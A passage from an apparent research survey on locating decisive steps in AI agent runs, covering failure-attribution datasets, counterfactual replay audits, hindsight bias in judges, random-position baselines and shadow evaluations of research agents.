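A simpler approach is to give a model a finished log and ask which step mattered most. *SE-Agent* (2025), a system that improves software agents by revising and combining their attempts, includes a prompt for finding the "single most influential critical decision point". The prompt's example is an eight-step run in which the agent searches one folder for a function, finds nothing, lists the folders, and then finds the function in another. In the sample answer, the critical step is the successful search. That search was a turning point but hardly a branching decision, since a competent agent would have searched that folder sooner or later. *SE-Agent* uses the chosen step to guide revisions and doesn't test whether changing it would alter the outcome.

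Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive step more exactly. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

where τ′ is the run with that mistake corrected. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the answer. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by teams of language-model agents on questions that often require web browsing. Three experts read the logs and marked the decisive steps, which took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Depending on the expert, 15% to 30% of the labels were uncertain, and the group discussed those until they reached a consensus. They did not correct the steps and run the agents again.

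In τ′, the definition also changes the actions after the correction "to ensure correctness". If every action after step t is correct, fixing almost any mistake at step t will lead to success, even a mistake the agent would have recovered from. The definition therefore comes close to picking the earliest mistake. To test an agent's judgment, the evaluator needs to know what happens when the same agent continues after the correction and can still make its usual mistakes.

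Models have become much better at matching the experts' labels, but they still miss most of the labeled steps in long runs. The best method in 2025 found the exact step in 14.2% of cases. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. These found 43% to 52% of the labeled steps in runs averaging nine steps, and 25% to 39% in runs averaging 29 steps, though a research run can be ten times as long. The percentages for the 29-step group imply only about 28 test runs, so the best and worst models differed by four runs.

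Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' activations contain more information about the labeled step than their answers do. A simple classifier trained on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model found the step in 48% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were correct in at most 14%. Such a classifier could do a first pass over many logs with little compute, but it learns to reproduce the experts' labels, including any mistakes.

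Finding errors in a run is easier than deciding which one affected the result. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), model judges located 86% of the 281 errors that people had marked in a set of agent logs, compared with 49% for an earlier judge. Those figures don't count false alarms, and a run can contain many errors that have no effect on its result.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished log isn't enough to tell what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. They had two language-model coders examine 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found only one paper that restored a run partway through and continued the same agent, and the other found three. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, that replays a run up to a chosen step, inserts an error and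 continues. Because the location of the error is known, the dataset is useful for testing judges. It is less useful for finding research decisions, since an inserted error may not resemble any choice the agent would have made.

### Where an error appears and where the agent chose it

Even when a judge finds a real error, the step where it becomes visible is often a poor fork point. Suppose an agent has several scans from each patient. At step 20, it splits the scans at random into training and test sets, so the same patient can appear in both. At step 60, it picks the model with the best test score, and at step 180, that model does badly on new patients. Freezing the run at step 180 tests whether the agent can explain the bad result. To test whether the agent can avoid that result, the run can be frozen at step 20, where it chose the faulty split. Step 60 is also worth testing, because the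 agent could still have checked the split before relying on the score.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, make a similar distinction in 2,790 runs by agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They divided each run into spans, each with one local aim, such as checking a source. Two language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked them against the log. A span counts as an error if the agent introduces or relies on a faulty claim that affects its answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses don't count. Neither do mistakes that the agent recovered from, which are the kind that Taste-Bench collects as detours.

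Errors appeared in 36.9% of the successful runs, so a good result does not show that the agent's choices were sound. An evaluator who searches only failed runs will miss these errors. Relative to how often each kind of work occurred, errors were much more common when agents made decisions or wrote final answers than when they retrieved information.

Wang and colleagues used these labels to build TELBench, a test of 1,000 runs in which a model has to pick out the erroneous spans. Their system, DRIFT, lists the agent's claims and records where the agent introduced each claim, where the agent first relied on it, and which later spans reused it. It then checks the evidence for each claim and traces unsupported ones forward through the run. DRIFT improved the accuracy of finding the first error by up to 30 percentage points.

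The list would also be useful for research runs because it gives an evaluator two possible fork points for each bad claim. In the scan example, the agent claims at step 20 that the test set is independent and first relies on that claim at step 60. However, TELBench contains no experiments, and a claim about an experiment may be harder to check from the log than a claim about a web page.

### Changing the step and running the agent again

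Some methods use hindsight only to choose candidate steps, which they then test. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from failed runs by an 8-billion-parameter agent. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions and scores them and the original from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65. The small agent then takes the alternative and continues on its own. If it succeeds, the step counts as verified.

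Having the small agent finish the run is a sensible choice, since an alternative that only a stronger model could carry out would not be better for this agent. But the procedure doesn't run the original action again, so it can't tell a better action from a second chance. Suppose a step makes no difference, and the agent succeeds from there 30% of the time whatever it does. If all five alternatives score above 0.65, the chance that at least one leads to success is

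1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

With five more attempts, the recorded action would have looked just as good as the alternatives. A fair comparison requires running as many continuations from it as from the alternatives.

Training on the verified steps raised the agent's accuracy on one set of web-research questions by 37%, to 49.5%, using 16% of the steps. So the method finds useful training examples, but as with GPT-4o's selection of steps in ATLaS, the result doesn't show that the choice at each step changed the outcome.

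Any rerun also depends on restoring the original state correctly, which can't be confirmed just by comparing restored copies with each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of each of 24 states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in nine states when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 states when 20% did. The snapshots omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined which calls would fail. The final score matched every time, so checking only scores would have missed the problem.

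Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, introduce a training method called DEEP-GRPO that branches only from failed attempts at math problems and search-based questions. It picks a position with probability proportional to

r² × σ(wr + b)

Here r is how far into the attempt the position lies, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first factor favors late positions, which fresh attempts rarely reach. The second estimates the chance of recovering from that position, with w and b fitted to earlier results. Recovery is usually harder late in a failed attempt, so the second factor usually falls as the first rises. With invented values of w = −6 and b = 3, the weight is 0.05 a quarter of the way through, 0.13 halfway, 0.10 at three quarters and 0.05 at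 the end.

This rule uses no information about what the model was doing at the chosen position, so it can't identify decisions. DEEP-GRPO also samples eight continuations from that position to estimate whether the attempt was still recoverable. On grade-school math it reached 67.7%, compared with 65.5% for a method that branched at high-entropy tokens. Late, recoverable positions can therefore be useful for training even if there is no evidence that the model made a decision there.

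A different test finds redundant steps in successful runs. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deletes a step from a successful run in a household simulator or an online shop, removes any later actions that are no longer possible, and replays the rest. If the task still succeeds, the step was redundant, but a failure doesn't prove it was necessary. In the paper's example, an agent opens a cabinet, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. The trip to the bathroom was pointless, but deleting only the return makes the run fail.

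This test can remove wasted steps from an evaluator's list, but a necessary step need not involve a choice, such as opening a closed cabinet to get clothes out. The test also works only for actions that change the environment, because replaying a fixed list of actions can't show how information affected the agent. Much of a research run is obtaining results and responding to them, so the test would leave many important steps unchecked.

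### Judges who know the ending

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known result as more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. Either can distort the search for forks. A judge might decide that an agent should have foreseen a problem that nothing in the prefix suggested, or blame a sensible experiment because it failed.

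In Pan and colleagues' review, human reviewers chose an option before seeing the outcomes and judged the options again afterward, but the results include only the second set of answers. Comparing the two sets would show how often seeing the outcomes changed a reviewer's mind.

Models may have similar problems. Wang and colleagues warn that a model reading a whole run can focus too much on the final answer and miss an earlier commitment. Knowledge of the outcome can also leak into the wording of the options. Before the wording filter, when shown only the options, the four judges picked the correct answer to the parallel software questions 76% to 86% of the time, even though the instructions for writing the options prohibited praise, blame and any mention of scores or hindsight. GPT-5.6 Sol may have described the winning options more favorably, or many of them may have been more sensible. Having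 a model that doesn't know the outcomes write the options would help distinguish these explanations.

The bias can even make a method's results seem confirmed when they aren't. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to diagnose its own finished runs in a household simulator and other settings. After being told whether a run succeeded, the agent lists the errors in it, with an exact quote for each. The method estimates how harmful each type of error is by checking whether runs with more of those errors fail more often than other runs of the same task. But an agent that knows a run failed may look harder for errors in it. Errors would then be associated with failure even if they hadn't caused it.

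The diagnoses did contain some information about which step was decisive. Zhu and colleagues ranked the steps of failed runs by the penalty each received and compared the ranking with a separate model's choice of the decisive step. The average of 1/rank for the chosen step was 0.494, compared with 0.266 for a random order. It would be 1 if the chosen step always ranked first. Because the separate model made its choice by reading the log, this result shows agreement between models, which could share the same bias.

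An evaluator can reduce outcome bias by identifying forks without seeing how the run ended. One model can read only the prefix and propose a fork with its options, and the evaluator can then use the recorded result to decide which option did better. The evaluator can measure the remaining bias by swapping the outcomes shown to a judge. If the swap changes which decision the judge rates as wiser, the judge is relying more on the result than on the evidence available at the fork.

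People can also set the standards before they look at the runs. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, an ICML keynote abstract, describes one such procedure, Automated Information Triage. Experts define what the evaluation should establish, what counts as success, and which milestones and files matter. Programs and model judges then search the logs for key decision points and link each one to its source, so an expert can review a short list. Fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder to invent a standard that fits the result, though experts may still be biased when applying the criteria. The presentation draws on an AI research and development case study, but the abstract gives no accuracy figures and lists the validity of the signals as an open question.

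## Do located forks beat positions picked at random?

Every method so far produces a list of steps to fork. An evaluator can test the list by comparing it with steps drawn at random from the same runs. If outcomes vary no more between the options at the listed steps than between the options at the random steps, the method isn't finding branching decisions.

For a fair comparison, the evaluator picks one step with the method and another at random. At both steps, the evaluator generates alternatives in the same way, chooses among them by the same rule, and runs the same number of continuations, so that only the position differs. The comparison of large and small entropy jumps came close to this, but it measured how far continuations diverged rather than which ones did better.

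### Why a successful branch isn't enough

*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for diagnosing and repairing failed runs, illustrates the problem. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes K small corrections, and the method reruns the later steps after each one. The step counts as responsible for the failure if any of the K reruns succeeds. As with the earlier method that tried five alternatives per step, a success may simply come from the extra attempts. The model that writes the corrections also sees feedback about the failure, so it may be able to insert the fix at almost any earlier step.

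Comparing the new branch with fresh continuations of the original action controls for lucky second attempts, but it doesn't test whether the step was well chosen. Suppose that at all 40 steps of a failed run, the best alternative succeeds 15% of the time and the recorded action 5%. Then even a step picked at random has an alternative that triples the success rate, so a real improvement at the chosen step isn't evidence that the method for choosing it is good at finding decisions.

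### The ALFWorld replay audit

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind, using ALFWorld, the household simulator from the entropy experiments. Zhang released the paper in August 2026, then retitled it, softened its conclusions and added the comparison with random positions.

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Zhang selected four steps spread through each of 43 runs, 172 steps in all. The five options at each step were the recorded action and four alternatives that the same model had proposed. Zhang restored the state, ran 16 continuations of every option, and then repeated this with new random seeds. That produced two independent banks of 13,760 continuations each, or 27,520 in all.

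Zhang used bank A to choose an alternative and bank B to measure how good it was, because the best of several noisy results usually overstates the true success rate. If four alternatives each have a true success rate of 10% and are each continued 16 times, the best-scoring one will succeed in about 18% of its continuations on average, by luck.

### How well replay estimates repeat

Comparing the two banks also shows whether replay gives consistent results. Zhang defined a step's effect as the success rate after the recorded action minus the average success rate after the four alternatives. Across the 172 steps, the effects in the two banks had a Pearson correlation of 0.736 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.330. Pearson measures how closely the values follow a straight line, while Spearman uses only their ranks.

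An invented example with five steps shows how the two can come apart:

| Step | Effect in bank A (points) | Effect in bank B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 |

Pearson is 0.99 here because both banks contain one very large effect at the same step. Spearman is exactly 0 because the banks put the other four steps in opposite orders. An evaluator can rely on either bank to find the most important step, but the ranking of the other four steps is noise.

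The real data are less extreme but similar. In bank B, only three of the 172 effects had a confidence interval that excluded zero. Running more continuations improved the agreement on size much more than the agreement on order:

| Continuations per option in bank A | Pearson with bank B | Spearman with bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

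The order was more repeatable within single runs, which matters more to someone choosing where to fork a particular run. The median Spearman correlation between the two banks within a run was 0.600, the same as between the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3. This median covers only 29 of the 43 runs, because in the other 14 at least one bank gave all four steps the same effect. The banks agreed on the order of 103 of the 150 pairs of steps that neither rated as tied, and another 108 pairs were tied in at least one bank. Leaving out these runs and pairs probably makes the agreement look better than an evaluator would find in practice.

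### Thirty failed runs

For the comparison with random positions, Zhang used the 30 runs that had failed. Each method chose one of the four steps in a run. The confidence method took the step where the model had given its action the lowest average log-probability per token. A model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had rated each action as −1, 0 or 1, and the judge method took the step with the lowest rating. At every chosen step, the same rule picked the alternative that had done best in bank A. These are the success rates in bank B:

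| Position | Best alternative | Original action | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| Lowest judge rating | 10.4% | 5.4% | 5.0 |
| One random step | 6.9% | 3.8% | 3.1 |
| Average of all four steps | 7.9% | 4.1% | 3.8 |

Alternative actions at the low-confidence steps succeeded only 3.33 points more often than those at random steps, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. By chance, the alternatives at the randomly drawn steps had also done slightly worse than average. Against the average of all four steps, the advantage falls to 2.3 points, and the interval again includes zero. Switching to the alternative at the low-confidence steps did gain 8.54 points over rerunning the original action, with an interval from 0.6 to 20.6, but that gain doesn't show that low-confidence steps are better places to fork than random ones.

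Zhang divides the 8.54 points into three parts. Switching actions at an average step gains 3.75 points. Low-confidence steps add 2.34 points because the alternatives there succeed more often than average, and another 2.45 because the original action does worse there than at other steps.

Zhang counts only the 2.34 as the value of choosing the position, which is right if the aim is to rescue failed runs. If the aim is to find branching decisions, the last part should arguably count too, because a decision's importance is the gap between its options. By that standard, low-confidence steps beat the average step by 4.8 points. This is a little more encouraging for using confidence to find branching decisions than the headline comparison, but no more certain, because Zhang gives no interval for the difference.

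The judge's advantage over random steps was 3.54 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 9.0. This comparison hardly tested fine judgment, because the judge had only three possible ratings. Several steps tied for the lowest rating in 27 of the 30 runs, and Zhang's rule broke those ties by taking the earliest. Early steps leave the agent more time to recover, whatever it does next, which may be why the original action also did well there.

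A follow-up picked positions using a score based on the probability the model assigned to each action when given the run's outcome. When the score was used to pick from all 36 to 50 eligible steps of a run, the best alternative succeeded 6.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% when it was used to pick from the original four. If the score were good at finding decisions, having more steps to pick from should have raised the success rate. But Zhang reports no interval for this difference either.

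The rule for choosing an alternative has to stay fixed when comparing positions. At the steps the same score picked from the original four, the first alternative on the list succeeded 2.7% of the time and the alternative that had done best in bank A succeeded 10.2%, a larger difference than any between positions. In the follow-up, with new continuations and the wider choice of steps, the better rule gained only 0.8 points, with an interval that included zero.

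These results don't rule out a benefit from locating methods. Zhang estimates that an experiment with 30 runs would detect a true 5-point advantage for low-confidence steps over random ones only about 46% of the time. With 80 runs the chance would be about 92%, and the extra 50 runs would take roughly 33 hours on one A100 GPU. The random baseline was also demanding because Zhang included only steps where the model had proposed four distinct alternatives, which already excluded many steps with no real choice.

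The result also comes from one 7-billion-parameter model doing household tasks, where even the better branches succeeded only about one time in ten. A stronger agent might recover from most bad steps, which would shrink the differences in outcome between options. But a research agent's choices might have larger and longer-lasting effects, which would make good positions easier to tell from random ones.

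### Which of the August figures survive?

In August, Zhang concluded that no signal identified the steps that mattered better than chance. Zhang had judged a signal no better than chance if its confidence interval overlapped the interval for a shuffled copy of its scores, but the intervals can overlap even when the difference between the signal and the shuffled copy is real.

The current version tests the same data by shuffling each signal's scores 10,000 times. In this test, the judge's ratings correlate modestly but detectably with the replay effects, with a median within-run correlation of 0.114 (interval 0.027 to 0.168, p = 0.0024). Zhang detected no correlation for the score based on the run's ending. A correlation of 0.11 is too weak for picking individual steps, and it could arise if the judge merely rates some types of action, or some stages of a run, lower than others.

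August's most quotable figure was that 30.5% of steps (540 of 1,768) had a measurable effect on the outcome. The count is correct, but it doesn't measure how common important decisions are. For each step, the older data had three continuations of the recorded action and 12 of the alternatives. If exactly one of the 15 succeeded, the effect is 1/3 if the success followed the recorded action and −1/12 if it followed an alternative, so it can't be zero even if the choice was irrelevant. The effect is zero only if the recorded action accounts for exactly a fifth of the successes. Zhang calculates that this arithmetic alone would produce about 537 nonzero effects. The 30.5% is therefore close to the share of steps from which some continuations succeeded and others failed. Only 24 steps (1.4%) had an interval that excluded zero, but with so few continuations, that share isn't a good estimate of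 how common important decisions are either.

For 13.1% of steps with Qwen and 26.8% with a similar-sized Llama model, 300 draws did not produce four distinct valid alternatives. Zhang reported in August that these steps had no alternative to test, but a step with three good alternatives would also fall into this group. Qwen was more confident on average at the excluded steps, so its audit covers fewer of the places where an agent might be confident and wrong.

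A rule that used the model's confidence to decide which steps to check flagged about 13% of them and caught 12% of the steps with nonzero effects. Flagging steps at random would have done as well. In these data, a nonzero effect means the outcome was still open at that step, so the rule failed to find steps with open outcomes, which isn't quite the same as failing to find decisions.

### Branching from a chosen user message

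An apparent second comparison comes from a study of customer-service agents, which forks conversations at the user's messages rather than the agent's decisions. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) had a model read a simulated conversation and pick the user message whose replacement would most change the agent's behavior. The model then wrote three replacements, and the agent continued from a saved state with the one least similar to the original message.

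Nakash and colleagues write that the picked messages changed behavior more than fixed positions did, and refer to their ablations. But the ablation has no condition with fixed positions. It compares branching with starting conversations over, using 12 conversations per task:

| Condition | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
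| 8 full, 4 continued from picked messages | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with a replacement message | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, with the most different replacement | 16.2 | 81 |

Choosing only the branch position found more failures per token, but in fewer tasks. The gain per token is weak evidence that the positions were well chosen, because branching from any later message avoids generating the opening again. Failures turned up in more tasks only when the user also said something new. To attribute that improvement to the positions, Nakash and colleagues would need to test equally different replacements at randomly chosen messages.

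### Random controls in training

Some training experiments include a random control, and their results conflict. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained search agents by branching at high-entropy steps. Choosing the branch points at random lowered the agents' F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, by 2.2 points and the score a model judge gave them by 2.4. By contrast, DEEP-GRPO's rule, which ignores what the model is doing at a position, beat branching at high-entropy tokens.

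*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested position in a different way, by varying which turns received credit for a good result during training. Each version of its 14-billion-parameter model learned from the same recorded attempts at retail customer-service tasks. Spreading credit over every turn gave a score of 0.563 on new tasks. Concentrating it on turns that moved the shop's database toward the goal gave 0.510, and concentrating it on random turns gave 0.513. When these last two versions ran from the same seeds, their scores differed by 0.014, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10.

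In 98% of attempts, all the measured progress came on a single turn, the final write to the database, although success took a chain of five to eight tool calls. The agent first had to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product. An evaluator who relied on visible progress would therefore pick a turn that only carried out earlier choices, much like the command that starts a training job.

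Training results are only indirect evidence about fork points, but the shuffled control is easy to copy. An evaluator can keep the number of forks per run the same, move them to random steps, and check whether results get worse.

### Planted decisions

Researchers can also test a locating method on runs built to have a known decisive step. Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on a simulated three-step run whose middle step determined the outcome, and the tool found that step. With only three steps, though, a random guess is right a third of the time.

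A longer simulated run would be a harder test. If a 300-step run contains five planted decisions and a method may pick ten steps, random picks will include at least one planted decision in only about 16% of runs. A good method should do much better, and the evaluator can count the decisions it missed, which is impossible in a real run.

Zhang simulated runs with a known success probability for every option and three continuations of each. When the true correlation between a signal and the effects was about 0.25, noise reduced the measured correlation to about 0.12 on average. The judge's measured correlation of 0.114 may therefore understate how well its ratings track the true effects. Zhang tried to correct for this but withdrew the correction after it failed a simulated test with a preset pass mark.

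These artificial runs contain only probabilities and outcomes, so they can test the statistics of replay but not a method that reads plans. To test such a method, an evaluator has to plant decisions in real tasks. The damaged embedding matrix is a good example to follow, because anyone who knows the task can tell that committing to rescaling is a bad decision, whatever the agent writes about it in its log. A set of such tasks would give evaluators known decisions inside ordinary research logs, though they would still have to find the step where each agent made its choice.

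### The same test on research runs

In real research runs, a method could beat a uniform random draw just by preferring steps that edit code or launch experiments. The evaluator should therefore add a second, stricter baseline that draws random steps of the same action type as the located forks, from about the same point in the run. Beating only the uniform baseline would show that the method can recognize the kinds of steps where decisions occur, but the method would have to beat the matched baseline to show that it can tell which of those steps matter.

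A model that isn't told how each position was chosen should write the alternatives. If it finds no plausible alternative at a random step, the step should stay in the comparison with a gap of zero. Dropping such steps would leave only random steps that already look like decisions, and would understate how much a good method contributes.

The continuations should come in two batches, as in Zhang's audit, one to decide which option is better and one to measure by how much. Suppose an evaluator takes 80 runs, with one located and one random step in each, two options per step, and ten continuations per option split between the batches. That makes 3,200 continuations. If each costs $50, half the price of a $100 run, the model usage comes to $160,000, excluding GPU time for the experiments. The figure of 80 runs comes from the household estimate, and research scores may vary more or less than the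 scores in that estimate.

The runs should also come from many tasks. Agents working on the same task tend to face the same few choices, so 80 runs of eight tasks would be much weaker evidence about research in general than 80 runs of 80 tasks. The sample should include successful runs as well as failed ones. A method tested only on failed runs might be good at finding mistakes but miss the steps where an agent chose well and a weaker agent would not have.

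## Which research decisions leave no fork to find?

Every method so far is designed to find a step where the agent did something that mattered. But some of the worst research failures are omissions, which don't appear even in the code, where silent decisions can be found. The agent may stay on a dead approach, skip a control, stop too early, leave its budget unused, or never think of a better idea.

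### Six days and $3,000

The most detailed evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran "shadow evaluations" on two unpublished papers. For each one, they gave an agent the paper's central question and asked the paper's authors to grade the result like a conference submission. The Personas paper is about measuring and controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from data tables, and the agent had to design an alarm for when such a model becomes less accurate on new, unlabeled data.

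Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had a virtual machine, web access, GPU credits, $3,000 for model usage and 120 hours, later extended by 24. They could check their remaining time and money at any point. They could also get reviews from a separate model that saw only the finished PDF, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The agents handled nearly all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

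According to the logs, the agents settled early. The Personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours evaluating three methods. A quick test of the first gave some positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and ended its exploration after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a seventh. Instead, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result.

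Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and Kirgis and colleagues found no fundamental change of approach after that. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than reconsidering their approach. They could have started over with subagents that had no memory of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. Both spent less than half of their API budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

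The Personas agent compared its trait-trained models with random directions in weight space. In the reviews, David Africa, one of the paper's authors, wrote that the agent should also have fine-tuned a model on general instruction data as a control. Without that control, the agent could not tell whether some of the measured structure came from fine-tuning of any kind.

An agent is sometimes right to give up an approach early. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, knew from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work. The agent was right to drop them, but wrong to treat a few failures as proof that nothing would work and stop searching.

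### Why all four methods miss them

An agent that never thinks of starting over won't mention it in a plan. The Personas run is a partial exception, because its plan named two methods that the agent then ignored. An evaluator could find such cases by listing planned work that has no matching action later in the log. The list would be long, since agents often depart from their plans for harmless reasons.

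Entropy misses this kind of decision because the agent is nearly certain at each step. Suppose an agent on a failed approach has a 0.1% chance of starting over at each step. The entropy of that choice is only 0.011 bits, far below the 0.29 bits for the agent that checked for leaked test data 5% of the time. Yet over 500 such steps, the first agent has a 39% chance of starting over at least once.

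The same example shows why sampled continuations don't help much. Suppose that starting over at any step raises the chance of success from 10% to 60%. Continuations from the beginning of the 500 steps succeed about 30% of the time, compared with 10% from the end. Never starting over therefore lowered the recorded run's chance of success by about 20 percentage points, but no single step accounts for more than 0.05 of a point. Repeatedly halving the run would still end at one step, but chance would determine which one. About 60 continuations from each end would be enough to detect the total loss, but not to attribute it to any one step.

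If the chance of starting over is practically zero, even the two ends look the same. The shadow evaluations may be close to this case. Kirgis and colleagues report similar failures in all five of their runs and suspect that several more weeks would not have led the agents to a positive result.

Hindsight methods need a successful attempt or a recovery to learn from, and none of the five runs has either. Comparing two failed runs can reveal only how they differ, so it misses whatever both lack. The human authors' paper partly fills this gap by showing that a better result was possible. But it doesn't show at which step the agent could have turned toward that result, since the authors had worked on the question for months and never shared the agent's prefix.

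### A second model and the limits of the evidence

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake and used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of those two days went into trying different hypotheses, and it started scaling up a candidate only after spending most of the money. Its experiments were again too small and its draft contained no novel contribution, although it found and used a dataset with a real-world shift.

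The budget results compare the two models under different conditions. In the rerun, an outer loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left, so it couldn't end its run early as the Opus agents did.

The evidence is also limited. It covers two research questions, and two of the five runs were pilots without extended reasoning. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, and they had to use judgment in reading the logs. Their coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or had become locked into a belief. The task required a paper and gave no option to abstain, which may have led the TabPFN agent to write up its negative result.

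The times and spending figures don't depend on the reviewers' opinions, so they are fairly strong evidence that the agents settled early and left money unspent. It is much less certain whether these omissions changed the outcome, because nobody restored the runs and made the agents start over.

### Freezing on a schedule

An evaluator who can't tell where an omission happened can choose the fork points in advance, though this is still a proposal, as is freezing at events. Freezing a 120-hour run every 12 hours gives nine fork points. If there was a period longer than 12 hours in which a change of course would have helped, at least one of them will fall within it. Nine randomly chosen times would all miss a given 12-hour period 39% of the time. Random times are better, however, for estimating how much of a run the agent spent on the wrong course, because they can't line up with a regular pattern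 in its work.

At most of these points, continuing will be the right choice, and someone who knows the subject has to judge each one. The evaluator's question can also give the answer away, as when "Should you start over?" raises an option the agent had not thought of. "What will you do next?" is more neutral, but it still interrupts the agent.

Letting the agent continue without a question avoids the hint, but each continuation may take a day or more to show whether the agent changes course. Running the same prefix both with and without the question would distinguish an agent that can't recognize a bad approach from one that can but doesn't stop to look for it. The second kind starts over only when asked.

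The 24-hour extension in the shadow evaluations happened to work like an interruption. Both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated below acceptance, with notes on what they would do with more time. After the extension, the Personas agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. The TabPFN agent finished with another "Weak Reject" and 59% of its API budget unspent. Early stopping is the easiest omission to test by interruption, because every run has a last step where an evaluator can tell the agent to continue.

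### Freezing when something happens

Tying the schedule to events can narrow it to moments when a researcher would normally stop and think, such as after a surprising result, after a bad review, or when half the budget is gone. The TabPFN run had ten rounds of review and revision, and each is a natural place to ask whether to keep revising or try something else.

A trigger based on spending half the API budget would never have fired in the two main shadow evaluations. Cai and colleagues had a similar problem with their trigger for stalled runs. A safer rule is to freeze when half the money or half the time is gone, whichever comes first.

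A review also tells the agent what is wrong, so freezing the run after the review tests how the agent responds to criticism. An evaluator has to freeze the run before the review to test whether the agent can notice the problem unaided. A negative review is informative only if the reviewer sometimes gives positive ones. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft of two poor papers, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognized poor quality or would have rejected any paper.

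The agent sometimes makes the right decision after an event. At one point in the TabPFN run, a replication on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, and the agent checked the statistics and found an error. An evaluator should keep such cases, or the test will favor agents that change course after every surprise. But an evaluator who looks for events will still miss omissions that cause none, such as a control that nobody runs.

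### Asking experts what is missing

Experts can name options that never came up in the run. Africa suggested taking the personality traits from an established scheme, such as psychology's five-factor model, instead of a hand-picked list that included "formal" and "cheerful". Nguyen asked why the TabPFN agent had reimplemented a rival method whose code was public. An evaluator can turn either comment into a fork by going back to the step where the agent made its choice and forcing the expert's option.

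Some sensible suggestions wouldn't change the result. Nguyen also asked for more datasets with real shifts, but wrote that adding them would not raise the score unless the paper had a genuinely new detection method. By Nguyen's account, adding datasets therefore fails the condition that expected outcomes must differ. Asking experts how much each suggestion would change their score, as on the review form, helps remove such options before anyone runs continuations.

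The main constraint is the experts' time, since a careful review takes days and few people know each question well enough. Experts can also mistake their own solution for the only good one. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of the original, which included an unsupervised search for traits. Testing whether an agent proposes that search would largely test whether it can guess the original approach. To reduce this bias, an evaluator can show several experts only the prefix and keep the options that more than one of them names.

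A model could draft the list, and the experts would then mainly have to rank the objections. The AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human reviews, including the one about hand-picked traits, but made the serious ones hard to pick out among the minor ones.

### Building decisions into the task

The last approach is to design a task around decisions that the evaluator already knows. In October 2026, Anthropic published a trial with this design, which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They had 50 analysts use Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory program helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommend what to do with it. The task contained five decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists as follows:

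| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time | Adjusted comparison of levels |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | Full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

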